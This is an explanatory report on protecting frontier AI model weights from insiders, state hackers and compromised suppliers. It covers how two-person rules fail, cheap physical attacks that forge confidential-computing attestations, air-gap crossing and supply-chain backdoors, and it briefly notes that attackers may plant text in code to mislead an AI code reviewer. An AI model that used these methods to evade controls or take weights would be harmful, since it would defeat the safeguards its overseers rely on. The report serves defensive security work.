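Access limits and two-person rules work better if the people involved are trustworthy. Thiergart and colleagues assign every position in an organisation to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to the most capable models and to critical infrastructure. These levels are separate from RAND's security levels, which apply to whole systems.

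| Level | Position | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary corporate access | Baseline checks, repeated every 18 months; periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Between SenL-1 and SenL-3 | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Between SenL-2 and SenL-4 | More intensive than SenL-2 | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
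| SenL-4 | Below custodian | Interviews with the person and with referees | Acknowledge dual authorization; report travel |
| SenL-5 | Custodian of the weights | Same interviews, repeat checks every 13 months, intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

All five levels use a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. The company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues consider such vetting inherently limited against sophisticated adversaries. A foreign intelligence service can prepare someone to pass these checks, and the company cannot search classified files for signs of that preparation.

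US agencies can do more to vet staff. According to a RAND toolkit for applicants, government vetting decides whether someone is fit for employment and whether they may hold a position of public trust or a security clearance. The SL5 draft suggests that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws to come closer to that standard. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also lists personnel security among the needs that a national programme should address.

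Even government vetting has missed spies for years. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI has called the most damaging spy in its history. Both worked for organisations with far greater powers to investigate their staff than an AI company has. The draft requires dual authorization because vetting is likely to miss someone, and no single person should be able to take the weights.

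Monitoring may catch some of the people whom vetting misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of the cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. Channels for reporting such signs could therefore help in a large minority of cases. But the figure excludes thieves who were never caught, and they may have shown fewer signs.

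RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for extensive screening every six months for staff with access to the weights, while the SL5 draft calls for screening its custodians every 13 months and relies more on continuous monitoring between checks. The draft leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard and how much monitoring the law allows in states such as California and Illinois.

### A worked example

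The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance per year of being compromised through bribery, coercion or a grudge, independently of the others. With n people and a chance p for each, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least two are compromised is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

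| People with access | At least one compromised in a year | At least two compromised in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.019% |

The middle column shows the risk if one person can take the weights alone, and the right-hand column shows the risk if the theft takes two. If 1,000 people keep their access, introducing a two-person rule reduces the risk from 63 to 26 percent. Cutting access to 50 people without such a rule reduces it to 4.9 percent. Both measures together reduce it to 0.12 percent, less than a five-hundredth of the original.

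The measures reinforce each other because the chance of two compromises in a small group falls with the square of the group's size. Halving the group roughly halves the chance of one compromise but cuts the chance of two to about a quarter.

The right-hand column overstates the risk in one way, because two compromised people may work for different attackers or never learn about each other. But a spy can stay in place for years. If compromises went undetected for a decade and nobody left, each person's chance of being compromised would grow to about 1 percent, and the chance of at least two among 50 people would be about 9 percent.

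The example also treats 0.1 percent as fixed, but a determined attacker would concentrate on the people who can copy the weights. Suppose a state identifies all 20 of them and targets them until each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is then 18 percent, higher than for 100 untargeted people at 0.1 percent each. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes proactive protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive materials, which a small group with access to the weights would need.

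### How the two-person rule fails

The figure of 0.12 percent for 50 people holds only if employees are recruited independently, and often they are not. A compromised employee knows which colleagues are in debt, angry or sympathetic to a cause. If a recruited employee had a 10 percent chance of bringing in a colleague, the yearly risk from that route alone would be 10 percent of 4.9 percent, or about 0.5 percent, which is four times the figure in the table.

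An attacker may also recruit two people separately. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes allegations that two Twitter employees passed information about users to Saudi officials. A jury convicted one of them in 2022, and the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* records his later re-sentencing. The case suggests that a government with one source inside a company may look for another, although it did not involve model weights or, as far as the charges show, a two-person rule. NIST, whose catalogue the SL5 draft builds on, advises organisations to consider rotating dual authorization duties so that the same two people do not always work together.

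Careless approvers weaken the rule even if nobody conspires. An engineer who receives dozens of requests a day may approve a colleague's without reading it. If that happened one time in five, a single dishonest employee among the 50 would succeed after a few attempts, and the risk would be close to the 4.9 percent for one compromise. Random checks would help, and so would limiting the number of requests, because people read them more carefully when they are rare.

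A hacker who takes over two employees' accounts can get around a two-person rule by making a request from one account and approving it from the other. RAND's 24-hour delay is meant to stop an attacker from doing this overnight with several employees' devices. Physical security keys also help because a remote intruder cannot press the button, but the intruder can wait until the owner presses it for some other purpose.

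Administrators may be able to bypass the two-person rule. They might use an emergency route for urgent repairs, which RAND notes is common where code changes need several approvals. They might also force a change through, edit the files directly or add a second account to the list of approvers. If any of five administrators could do this alone, the yearly risk from them would be 0.5 percent, again about four times the risk of two compromises among 50 people. A developer can require two people to approve changes to the rule itself and keep the logs where administrators cannot alter them. It still needs a plan for emergencies, when waiting for a second approver could do harm.

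### Staff under threat

Some insiders help attackers only because they are coerced. RAND observes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them. States can threaten prison or put pressure on relatives in their territory. The report cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families.

Attackers can also create the leverage themselves. They might persuade an employee to copy one unimportant file, then reveal that this was a serious offence and threaten to report it unless the employee continues. They may also hide who they are, posing as a journalist to an employee who wants more openness, or as a campaigner to one who thinks AI is advancing too fast.

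Background checks do little to stop coercion, because the person coerced may have a clean record and no wish to betray anyone. A two-person rule helps more, because an employee who cannot copy the weights alone is less useful to threaten and can truthfully tell an attacker so. The attacker would have to coerce a second person, who might report it. The rule protects staff from threats only if attackers know about it, which is a reason to disclose that it exists but keep the details secret.

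Employees under threat also need to be able to ask for help without losing their jobs. The SL5 draft's requirements to report foreign contacts and travel could reveal early that someone has approached an employee, but they could also discourage people from admitting to a small mistake. RAND recommends warning staff that the company will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files, even when it results from negligence. That warning may deter a thief, but it may also give more leverage to a blackmailer who has already tricked someone into breaking a rule.

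### Experience in other fields

Organisations that use two-person rules rarely publish how many thefts the rules have prevented, so most publicly known cases are failures. The US military has long required two authorised people for access to nuclear weapons, and there is no publicly confirmed theft of one of these weapons. Guards, locks and the difficulty of moving a warhead also help prevent theft, so it is hard to say how much the two-person rule contributes.

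Procedures that involve several people can still fail if each assumes someone else has checked. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people had failed to do required checks, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised the warheads were missing. A developer might take even longer to notice a theft of weights, because the original files would still be in place.

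Edward Snowden was a contractor working as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA) when he copied large numbers of secret documents. In 2013, after the leak, the NSA's director announced a two-person rule for administrators, and later a plan to cut their number by about 90 percent. But a 2016 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. A fast-growing company is likely to find this difficult too, since an intelligence agency struggled with it even after such a large leak.

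Large technology firms commonly require a second engineer to review code changes, but this does not stop staff from taking what they are allowed to read. In 2024 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a Google employee for moving AI trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese companies. Staff could hardly work if they needed a second person's approval to read every document. Such a rule is more practical for protecting weights, because few jobs require copying them.

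These cases support the two-person rule as a barrier to a single thief, but they don't show how often it works. They also suggest that the main difficulty is getting busy people who trust each other to follow the rule every day.

### The recorder in the conference room

Controls on weights do not protect spoken conversations. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff in San Francisco found an audio recorder behind the television in a conference room for executives. It was wrapped in toilet paper and connected to the television's USB port. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which relays a Justice Department statement, OpenAI determined that the device had been there since about September 28 and that its contents were encrypted.

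On October 9, the FBI arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. They say that he was not authorized to enter the room, but that cameras recorded him near it on several dates. They also allege that he used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars, and that security staff later found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and ID. He is presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

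Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The company also said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices around the building. If the allegations are true, he was an insider seeking information that no limit on access to the weights would have protected.

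When executives discuss research results or future products, they may reveal the algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, which a competitor could use without any weights. Discussions of the company's security arrangements could help someone steal the weights later. RAND notes that eavesdroppers can obtain passwords, keys or material for extortion.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers think AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. In this case, the relevant access was to a conference room, which according to Tucker had no security camera when someone installed the bugging device. A locked door, a camera, a disabled USB port or regular searches for devices would have addressed the threat more directly than a two-person rule for copying files.

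The frameworks include some of these measures, but mostly for the places that hold the weights. As part of physical security for weights, RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a thorough search for unauthorised devices about once a month, so a recorder could run for weeks before anyone found it. The SL5 draft requires soundproof construction for Red Zones, but an ordinary meeting room with no connection to the protected network could fall outside them. A developer that wants to protect its conversations would have to extend these measures to the rooms where executives and researchers talk, or keep sensitive discussions inside the protected areas.

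## What still holds when an attacker can break software or reach the hardware?

Expiring permissions, approval workflows and most other limits on staff run as software, so an attacker who can break the software can get around them. The criminal group from the first section might do this using zero-days, which can let it take over a computer without a password or an accomplice. A technician in a data centre can tamper with the machine itself. Controls that still work against such attacks depend on something the attacker has not broken, such as the capacity of a cable or the walls of a room.

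### Why patching does not stop zero-days

Promptly installing updates that fix known flaws stops many attackers, because published flaws are easy to exploit. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows 21 days to install security updates on production systems, and SL3 allows seven days for critical ones. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, although an update fixing it had been available for more than two years.

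No patch exists for a zero-day. RAND cites its own 2017 finding that outsiders typically discover such a flaw about five years after the first exploit developer does. If a flaw stays secret for five years, installing the eventual patch two weeks sooner shortens exposure by less than 1 percent.

Zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so a criminal group with $1 million could buy several of the cheaper ones. States can collect far more. According to RAND, Chinese law requires researchers to report zero-days to the government before they tell the vendor. An attacker with 50 zero-days is harder to stop than one with two, because it can also break the monitoring software and the backup defences.

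AI may reduce the skill needed to find these flaws. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), lead author of the SL5 draft, described how someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the core of Linux, an operating system that many servers run. Models in late 2026 are much more capable than o3.

### A smaller attack surface

A system's attack surface is everything an attacker can interact with, including network services, drivers and software libraries. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Such an attacker will eventually find a flaw, so the defender should reduce the attack surface.

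Suppose software contains one exploitable flaw per 10,000 lines of code (an illustrative figure). A system of 10 million lines then has about 1,000 flaws. If the security team finds and fixes 90 percent of them, 100 remain. If the developer instead cuts the code that can reach the weights to 20,000 lines, that code contains about two flaws, and the team can examine every line. Nevo puts the codebases of leading AI developers at up to billions of lines, far too many to examine line by line.

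At SL3, RAND calls for code that touches the weights to offer only simple functions and include as little outside software as possible. SL4 extends this to staff devices, which must run a stripped-down operating system like a Chromebook's. It also requires all traffic between the weights and the outside world to pass through special hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs, including malicious code sent by an attacker.

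The main obstacle is that AI developers depend on large general-purpose tools. RAND thinks that popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict SL4 review because they rely on so many other packages, and that securing or replacing them would take a great deal of work. Thiergart argued in the talk that SL5 requires radically simpler systems, and listed designing simpler training software as an open problem.

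### Isolated networks

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues puts all work on the protected models inside an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. Within that network, it keeps the weights in the Weight Enclaves described in the previous section, so a flaw in experimental code running elsewhere on the network does not directly expose the weights.

Each enclave must fit inside a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. If a transfer exceeds an enclave's limit on outgoing data, staff must carry the data on encrypted disks. These rules would make it hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. The draft suggests, speculatively, that sites could exchange updates by disk once a day for some kinds of training.

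Less sensitive parts of the network can communicate over long distances through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. A hacker with a zero-day for one device would still have to break the other. The draft leaves open whether even this arrangement can withstand an attack by a state.

An air gap stops attackers who can only send data over the internet, but others can still cross it. RAND cites a report by the security company ESET that identified 17 malware frameworks from a 15-year period that were built to cross air gaps on USB devices. States are suspected of building all of them. One expert told RAND that classified networks with automatic leak tests recorded about 300 unintended communications a year. Attackers can also cause a breakdown and hope that staff will connect a repair device to the isolated network.

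RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for test software inside the protected system that constantly tries to contact the internet, so that defenders learn of an accidental connection before an attacker does. SL5 forbids staff from connecting outside devices even when the system is down.

Isolation also conflicts with selling access to a model. The SL5 draft covers training and internal use, and Thiergart's talk raised the question of whether a developer could keep running models at SL5 at all. RAND would permit sales through special tamper-resistant devices, which did not exist in 2024.

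### What makes layers independent

RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, meaning that each layer should hold even if all the others fail. Testers have to attack each layer separately, and if any one fails, RAND treats the whole system's security as having failed.

Many systems with several defences fail this test. One flaw in an operating system can defeat both a firewall and a login service running on it, and two encryption devices from one manufacturer may contain the same faulty code. Two separate programs are also a single layer if one administrator can switch off both.

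The benefit of adding security layers depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 20 percent chance of breaking each layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of breaking all of them is 4 percent for two layers, 0.16 percent for four and less than 0.0003 percent for eight. Now suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that the attacker can exploit a single flaw that defeats every layer. The total risk is then about 1.16 percent with four layers and 1.00 percent with eight, so the developer would do better to remove the shared flaw than to add four more layers.

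RAND lets the security team choose the layers. The best choices are controls that fail for different reasons, so a team that already relies on software controls should add one that doesn't depend on software.

### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can restrict how fast data leaves a protected system by connecting it to the outside through hardware with a low maximum speed, such as a slow cable. Even a hacker who controls every computer inside the system cannot make the cable faster. The SL5 draft treats this as a hard limit that holds even if nobody detects the theft.

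The protection depends on the size of the weights and the speed of the connection. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, sending one terabyte takes about nine days. At 100 kilobits per second, it takes a hundred times as long. The table also shows 100 gigabytes, which RAND cautiously assumes is the effective size of a one-terabyte file.

| Maximum outgoing speed | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
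|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 93 days |
| 5 percent of a 1-terabyte model per year (about 13 kilobits per second) | 20 years | 2 years |

The last row is RAND's example limit for SL4, which applies to all of a protected system's network connections together. Highly skilled attackers have to wait as long as anyone else for a transfer to finish. A criminal group that needs income within months would probably give up on a transfer that takes two and a half years, but a state agency might not. RAND's OC4 operations last about a year and its OC5 operations last several years, so an OC5 attacker could wait that long.

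A long transfer has drawbacks even for a patient attacker. If the defenders had a 1 percent chance of noticing the theft each week, the attacker would have only about a 27 percent chance of completing a two-and-a-half-year transfer unnoticed. The model might also be obsolete by then. Legitimate traffic uses part of the connection, which slows the theft further.

An attacker who has broken into ten enclaves holding the same model can send a different tenth of the weights out of each, which cuts the time needed to steal the model to a tenth. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk that holds the weights.

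At SL5, RAND allows up to 50 gigabytes a month, across all forms of communication, to leave a completely isolated network. That is 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of a 1-terabyte model. For a model of that size, protection would have to come mainly from RAND's other requirement, that several people review and approve each transfer.

### Why the experts disagree about these limits

RAND reports a "heated debate" among experts over limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits extremely useful and saw little harm to legitimate work. Others thought them ineffective and believed developers could not apply them without severe harm.

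Whether a developer can use a strict bandwidth limit depends partly on what it uses the model for. A token of text takes up roughly four bytes, so a connection of 100 kilobits per second can carry about 3,000 tokens per second, enough for about 60 people who each receive 50 tokens per second. A research team could work within this limit, but a company that serves millions of customers from one data centre could not.

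Thiergart and colleagues assume the protected models are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. They suggest ways to reduce that output, such as combining results inside the enclave or removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Their draft leaves the right limit on output speed as an open question. RAND warns that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

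### How confidential computing works

On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read the weights while the model is running, but confidential computing prevents this.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor, where ordinary software cannot read it.
2. The server loads the program that runs the model into a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program's code.
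3. The TEE creates its own pair of keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt data and a private one that decrypts it. The processor signs a report, called an attestation, that contains the fingerprint and the public key.
4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can open them, and sends them to the server.
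6. The TEE decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only its answers. The processor encrypts any protected data that it writes to the server's main memory.

This defends against an attacker who has taken over the host, which is the server's operating system and the other software around the TEE, and against a curious operator, such as a cloud company's administrator. Either would find only encrypted data. The junior engineer gains nothing from administrator rights on the server unless they can also change the approved program.

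The security of the weights depends entirely on that program. RAND requires that it be unable to output the weights or their key, and that experts audit and sign it. The SL5 draft adds that an attacker might combine several permitted operations, each harmless alone, to extract data. It suggests making the hardware accept operations only in an approved order, or having developers bundle them into larger programs and check each bundle.

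The technology has also had flaws that attackers could exploit without physical access to the server. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's version, and HyperTheft, a 2024 technique for extracting model weights.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, though in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use with AI models. In a 2026 study by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked its adoption as the fourth most important priority for AI security.

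### Cheap attacks on memory encryption

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing within weeks of one another. The targets included Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the companies' confidential computing technologies for server processors.

The Battering RAM attack costs under $50 and WireTap about $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. The third attack, TEE.fail, uses second-hand equipment that costs less than $1,000 (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that TEE.fail takes about three minutes.

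| Attack | Equipment cost | Access needed | Outcome | Vendors' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Physical access to a DDR4 server | Read and changed memory protected by SGX; falsified attestation on SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Physical access to a DDR4 server with SGX | Forged convincing SGX attestations | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Physical access to a DDR5 server and control of its operating system | Extracted Intel attestation keys and secret keys from a system protected by SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

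The need for physical access protects developers from the criminal group in the first section, which works from abroad. A dishonest data centre operator can reach the server and already controls its operating system, so these attacks work best for one of the people whom customers often hope confidential computing will exclude. A state agency with moderate technical skill could also use them if it controlled the building.

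The forged attestations are especially serious for model weights because an attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. A developer who trusts the false report would send the weights to that computer, where the attacker could read them. The attacker can steal the key from a server that holds no weights, so guarding the developer's own servers is not enough. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

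### Why the vendors leave such attacks out

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope for its threat model, the description of the attackers a product should resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, apparently a reply to the Battering RAM team, takes the same position.

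The vendors expect the data centre to provide physical security. But Chuang and colleagues found that many customers use the technology because they do not want to trust its operator. These customers may have almost no protection against a physical attack with a $50 device, even if they are well protected against expensive remote attacks.

Chuang and colleagues trace the problem to Intel's choice of weaker encryption, which let it protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel indicated that it could not change this part of current processors through an update, so a later software fix is unlikely. Intel (2026) describes a mode of TDX with cryptographic integrity checks, which can reveal that someone has altered the memory but would not by themselves reveal an attacker who only reads it.

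Vendors do sometimes fix flaws outside their threat models. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a different physical attack that could let an intruder run code on the security processor inside its chips. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these updates as an extra layer of defence.

Customers can also refuse to trust an attestation until they know where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the processor is in a secure data centre, or accepting only individual processors on an approved list. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless, but the safety of an approved processor would still depend on the physical security of the room it is in.

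### Guarded rooms

RAND cites a database of more than 20,000 US data breaches, almost 12 percent of which involved a physical element. In a separate case, attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed keystroke recorders at the London offices of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui. The recorders could capture passwords as staff typed them, so the attackers did not need to break any encryption.

In the SL5 draft, the walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. Motion sensors cover the inside, and fences and controlled areas around the zone can help guards notice an intruder earlier. When traffic from a Weight Enclave leaves the zone, it runs through hardened pipes with alarms, even if it is encrypted.

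Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. An intruder who needed three minutes at a server could finish before the guards arrived. The outer barriers therefore have to delay intruders long enough for guards to reach them, and staff have to inspect the machines after every alarm. RAND's SL5 benchmark also calls for frequent inspections, for example weekly, for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices.

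These measures protect best against outsiders and people who have no reason to be near the servers. For technicians who need to be there, the draft relies on the escorts and two-person rules described in the previous section.

### Shielding against leaked signals

The radio waves and sounds a computer gives off, and small changes in its power use, can reveal the data it processes. The US government calls this problem, and the defences against it, TEMPEST. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room.

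Many experts think the signals carry too little information for anyone to steal all the weights this way. At one bit per second, a terabyte would take about 250,000 years. But a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes, and an attacker who also had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it. A limit on outgoing data cannot protect keys either, since 256 bits pass through a 100-kilobit-per-second connection in less than three milliseconds.

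At SL4, RAND asks for simple precautions, such as keeping servers out of sight of windows and away from thin walls shared with outsiders. The SL5 draft requires shielding that blocks radio signals, filtered power supplies and a ban on wireless equipment. It also calls for shielded racks around the machines that process the most capable models, but does not specify how strong the racks' shielding must be. Shielding matters most against an attacker who can get close to the building but not into the room.

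### Tamper protection and the state of AI chips

A tamper-protected device detects attempts to open or alter it and may respond by erasing its secrets. The SL5 draft requires this protection wherever weights are unencrypted inside an AI accelerator, a specialised processor such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU). An intruder who got past the guards would then risk destroying the data before reading it.

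RAND proposes a device modelled on the hardware security module, which stores a key, uses it on request and never releases it. Organisations that issue the internet's most important security certificates already protect their keys this way. The AI version would hold the weights, answer questions and allow limited further training, but would have no function for exporting them. It is much harder to build, because a key is a few hundred bits long, while the weights fill terabytes and many processors have to share them quickly.

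In 2024, RAND knew of no working tamper-proof module for weights, and Gekker and colleagues' experts still listed developing one as a priority in 2026, eighth in importance. RAND's specification requires Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, which appears to be an error because that US government standard has only four levels. Nevo notes that the US government has sometimes withheld its own anti-tamper technology from industry, and proposes funding to help companies adopt it.

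Commercial accelerators have offered some form of confidential computing since Nvidia's H100 in 2023. But in March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that even Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips fell short of the draft's requirements. The chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

TEE.fail shows why this dependence matters. Chuang and colleagues combined their forged Intel attestations with a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer, so they did not have to break into the GPU. The customer's checks succeeded even though the AI workload ran with no protection.

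The draft calls for accelerators that control their own memory, so that the rest of the server cannot read it even if an attacker has taken over the main processor. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC works this way, but it is not a commercial product. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its next platform, Vera Rubin, would extend confidential computing across the processors and connections of an entire rack. The draft also requires encrypted connections between chips, but these do not protect the chips themselves from tampering. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether accelerators that meet all the requirements will be available in time for SL5.

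## Which controls answer patient attackers and compromised suppliers?

An AI developer buys its processors, encryption devices and most of its software from other companies. An attacker who can't get into the developer's systems may tamper with one of those products before it arrives. This takes skill and can take years.

### What time gives an attacker

A patient attacker can do honest work until someone trusts them with more access, or wait for a mistake. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each week of briefly leaving a sensitive system exposed. An attacker's chance of seeing an opening is about 4 percent after a month of watching and about 79 percent after three years.

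A patient attacker can also get in before the defences exist. If a developer activates SL5 within six months, as the SL5 Task Force intends, an employee, server or software package that an attacker compromised two years earlier would already be inside the new defences, unless the developer checked everything it brought in.

States seem to prepare access well before they need it. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies planned to place millions of implants, which are hidden software or hardware that let an attacker in later. The same agencies carried out only 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011.

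Patient attackers mainly use their time to compromise a supplier's product, get someone hired, or stay hidden in a network after breaking in. Each method needs different controls.

### Knowing which software is running

A component inventory lists every piece of outside software in a system, including the packages that other packages depend on. It shows the security team where to look after someone else discovers an attack, but it does not stop the attack. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a small logging program included in thousands of products. Many organisations had to search for weeks because they did not know which of their systems used it.

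Under RAND's SL1 benchmark, staff only have to review a program's reputation before using it. SL2 adds reviews of suppliers' security, and SL3 adds the inventory and requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer. RAND applies this to the whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

An inventory is more useful if it identifies the exact files. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends pinning each dependency to one version and recording its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The installer then rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. This check would have helped in December 2022, when an attacker uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular tool for training AI models. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version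 could receive the attacker's package, which collected passwords and keys from their machines.

The guide applies the same idea to training data and models. Developers should record the origin, version and hash of each dataset, and any processing they did. They should also sign every checkpoint (a snapshot of the model saved during training) and verify the signature before training continues. Otherwise, someone with access to the storage could alter the weights unnoticed between two stages.

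Hashes and signatures detect changes made to a file after the developer approved it. If the approved version already contained a backdoor (a hidden way in), the hash will still match.

### Provenance records and reproducible builds

Most programs reach their users in a form that people cannot easily read. The author writes source code, and a build system turns it into the finished program. An attacker who controls the build system can add malicious code that appears nowhere in the source.

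Russian state hackers compromised SolarWinds, a US company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. They had broken into the company's network by September 2019 and first tested whether they could insert a harmless change into Orion. In early 2020 they began inserting a backdoor. When a build started, their malware swapped one source file for a malicious version and restored the original afterwards, so engineers who reviewed the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the compromised software and sent it to about 18,000 customers as an ordinary update.

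A provenance record lists the source code, build system and settings used to produce a program. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an open industry framework for grading these records and the systems that create them. RAND mentions it as a model of concrete requirements.

| SLSA build level | What the software's producer must do | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
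| 1 | Publish a record of how it built the program | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
| 2 | Use a hosted build service that signs the record | Changes to the program after the build |
| 3 | Isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps | Most tampering during the build |

Even a level 3 record depends on the build service, because an attacker who fully controls the service can make it sign a false record. Reproducible builds reduce this dependence. The producer removes anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps, so that the same source code always gives an identical program. Several organisations can then build it on their own machines and compare hashes. An independent rebuild of Orion would have differed from the official update, exposing the tampering. The method fails if everyone uses the same compromised tool to build the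 program, a problem the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984.

Provenance records show where code came from, but not whether its author is honest. The person behind the XZ Utils backdoor, for example, did useful work on that open-source compression tool for more than two years and became one of its maintainers before adding malicious code. A provenance record would have correctly listed an official maintainer as the source.

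Only examining the code itself can reveal a dishonest author's work, and even that may not. A newer part of SLSA grades how organizations handle source code, and its top level requires two trusted people to review each change. But a skilled attacker can disguise a backdoor as an ordinary bug, and reviewers tend to look less closely at changes from a colleague whose earlier work was good. AI models can read far more code than people can, though Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may put text in the code to mislead an AI reviewer.

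### How long planted code has survived

The following cases are among the best documented. The times run from the first release of the malicious code to its discovery.

| Product | Time undetected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Juniper firewalls | More than three years, 2012 to 2015 | Juniper reviewed its own code |
| SolarWinds Orion | Almost nine months in 2020 | A customer, the security company FireEye, investigated a breach of its own network |
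| XZ Utils | About five weeks in 2024 | An engineer investigated why logins had become half a second slower |
| CCleaner, a tool for tidying computers | About four weeks in 2017 | A security company noticed suspicious behaviour on customers' machines |
| PyTorch test version | Five days in 2022 | PyTorch's maintainers learned of the malicious package |

The table includes only backdoors that someone eventually found, so the true times could be much longer. In most cases, people noticed what the code did after its release. None of the discoveries came from a provenance check.

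A developer could wait before installing new versions of software. A delay of 60 days would have avoided the malicious versions of PyTorch, CCleaner and XZ Utils, but not those of Orion or Juniper's firewalls. It would also leave known flaws unpatched for longer, a conflict discussed in a later section. The delay works only if other people install the software first and notice the problem. It doesn't protect against a backdoor in a product made for one developer, or against code that stays inactive until it reaches its target. The Orion backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting its operators, long enough to outlast many automated tests.

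### Checking hardware and the companies that make it

A finished chip is harder to inspect than code. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They require accelerators to run only firmware (the basic software built into a device) signed by the manufacturer, but this doesn't help if the manufacturer is the source of the problem.

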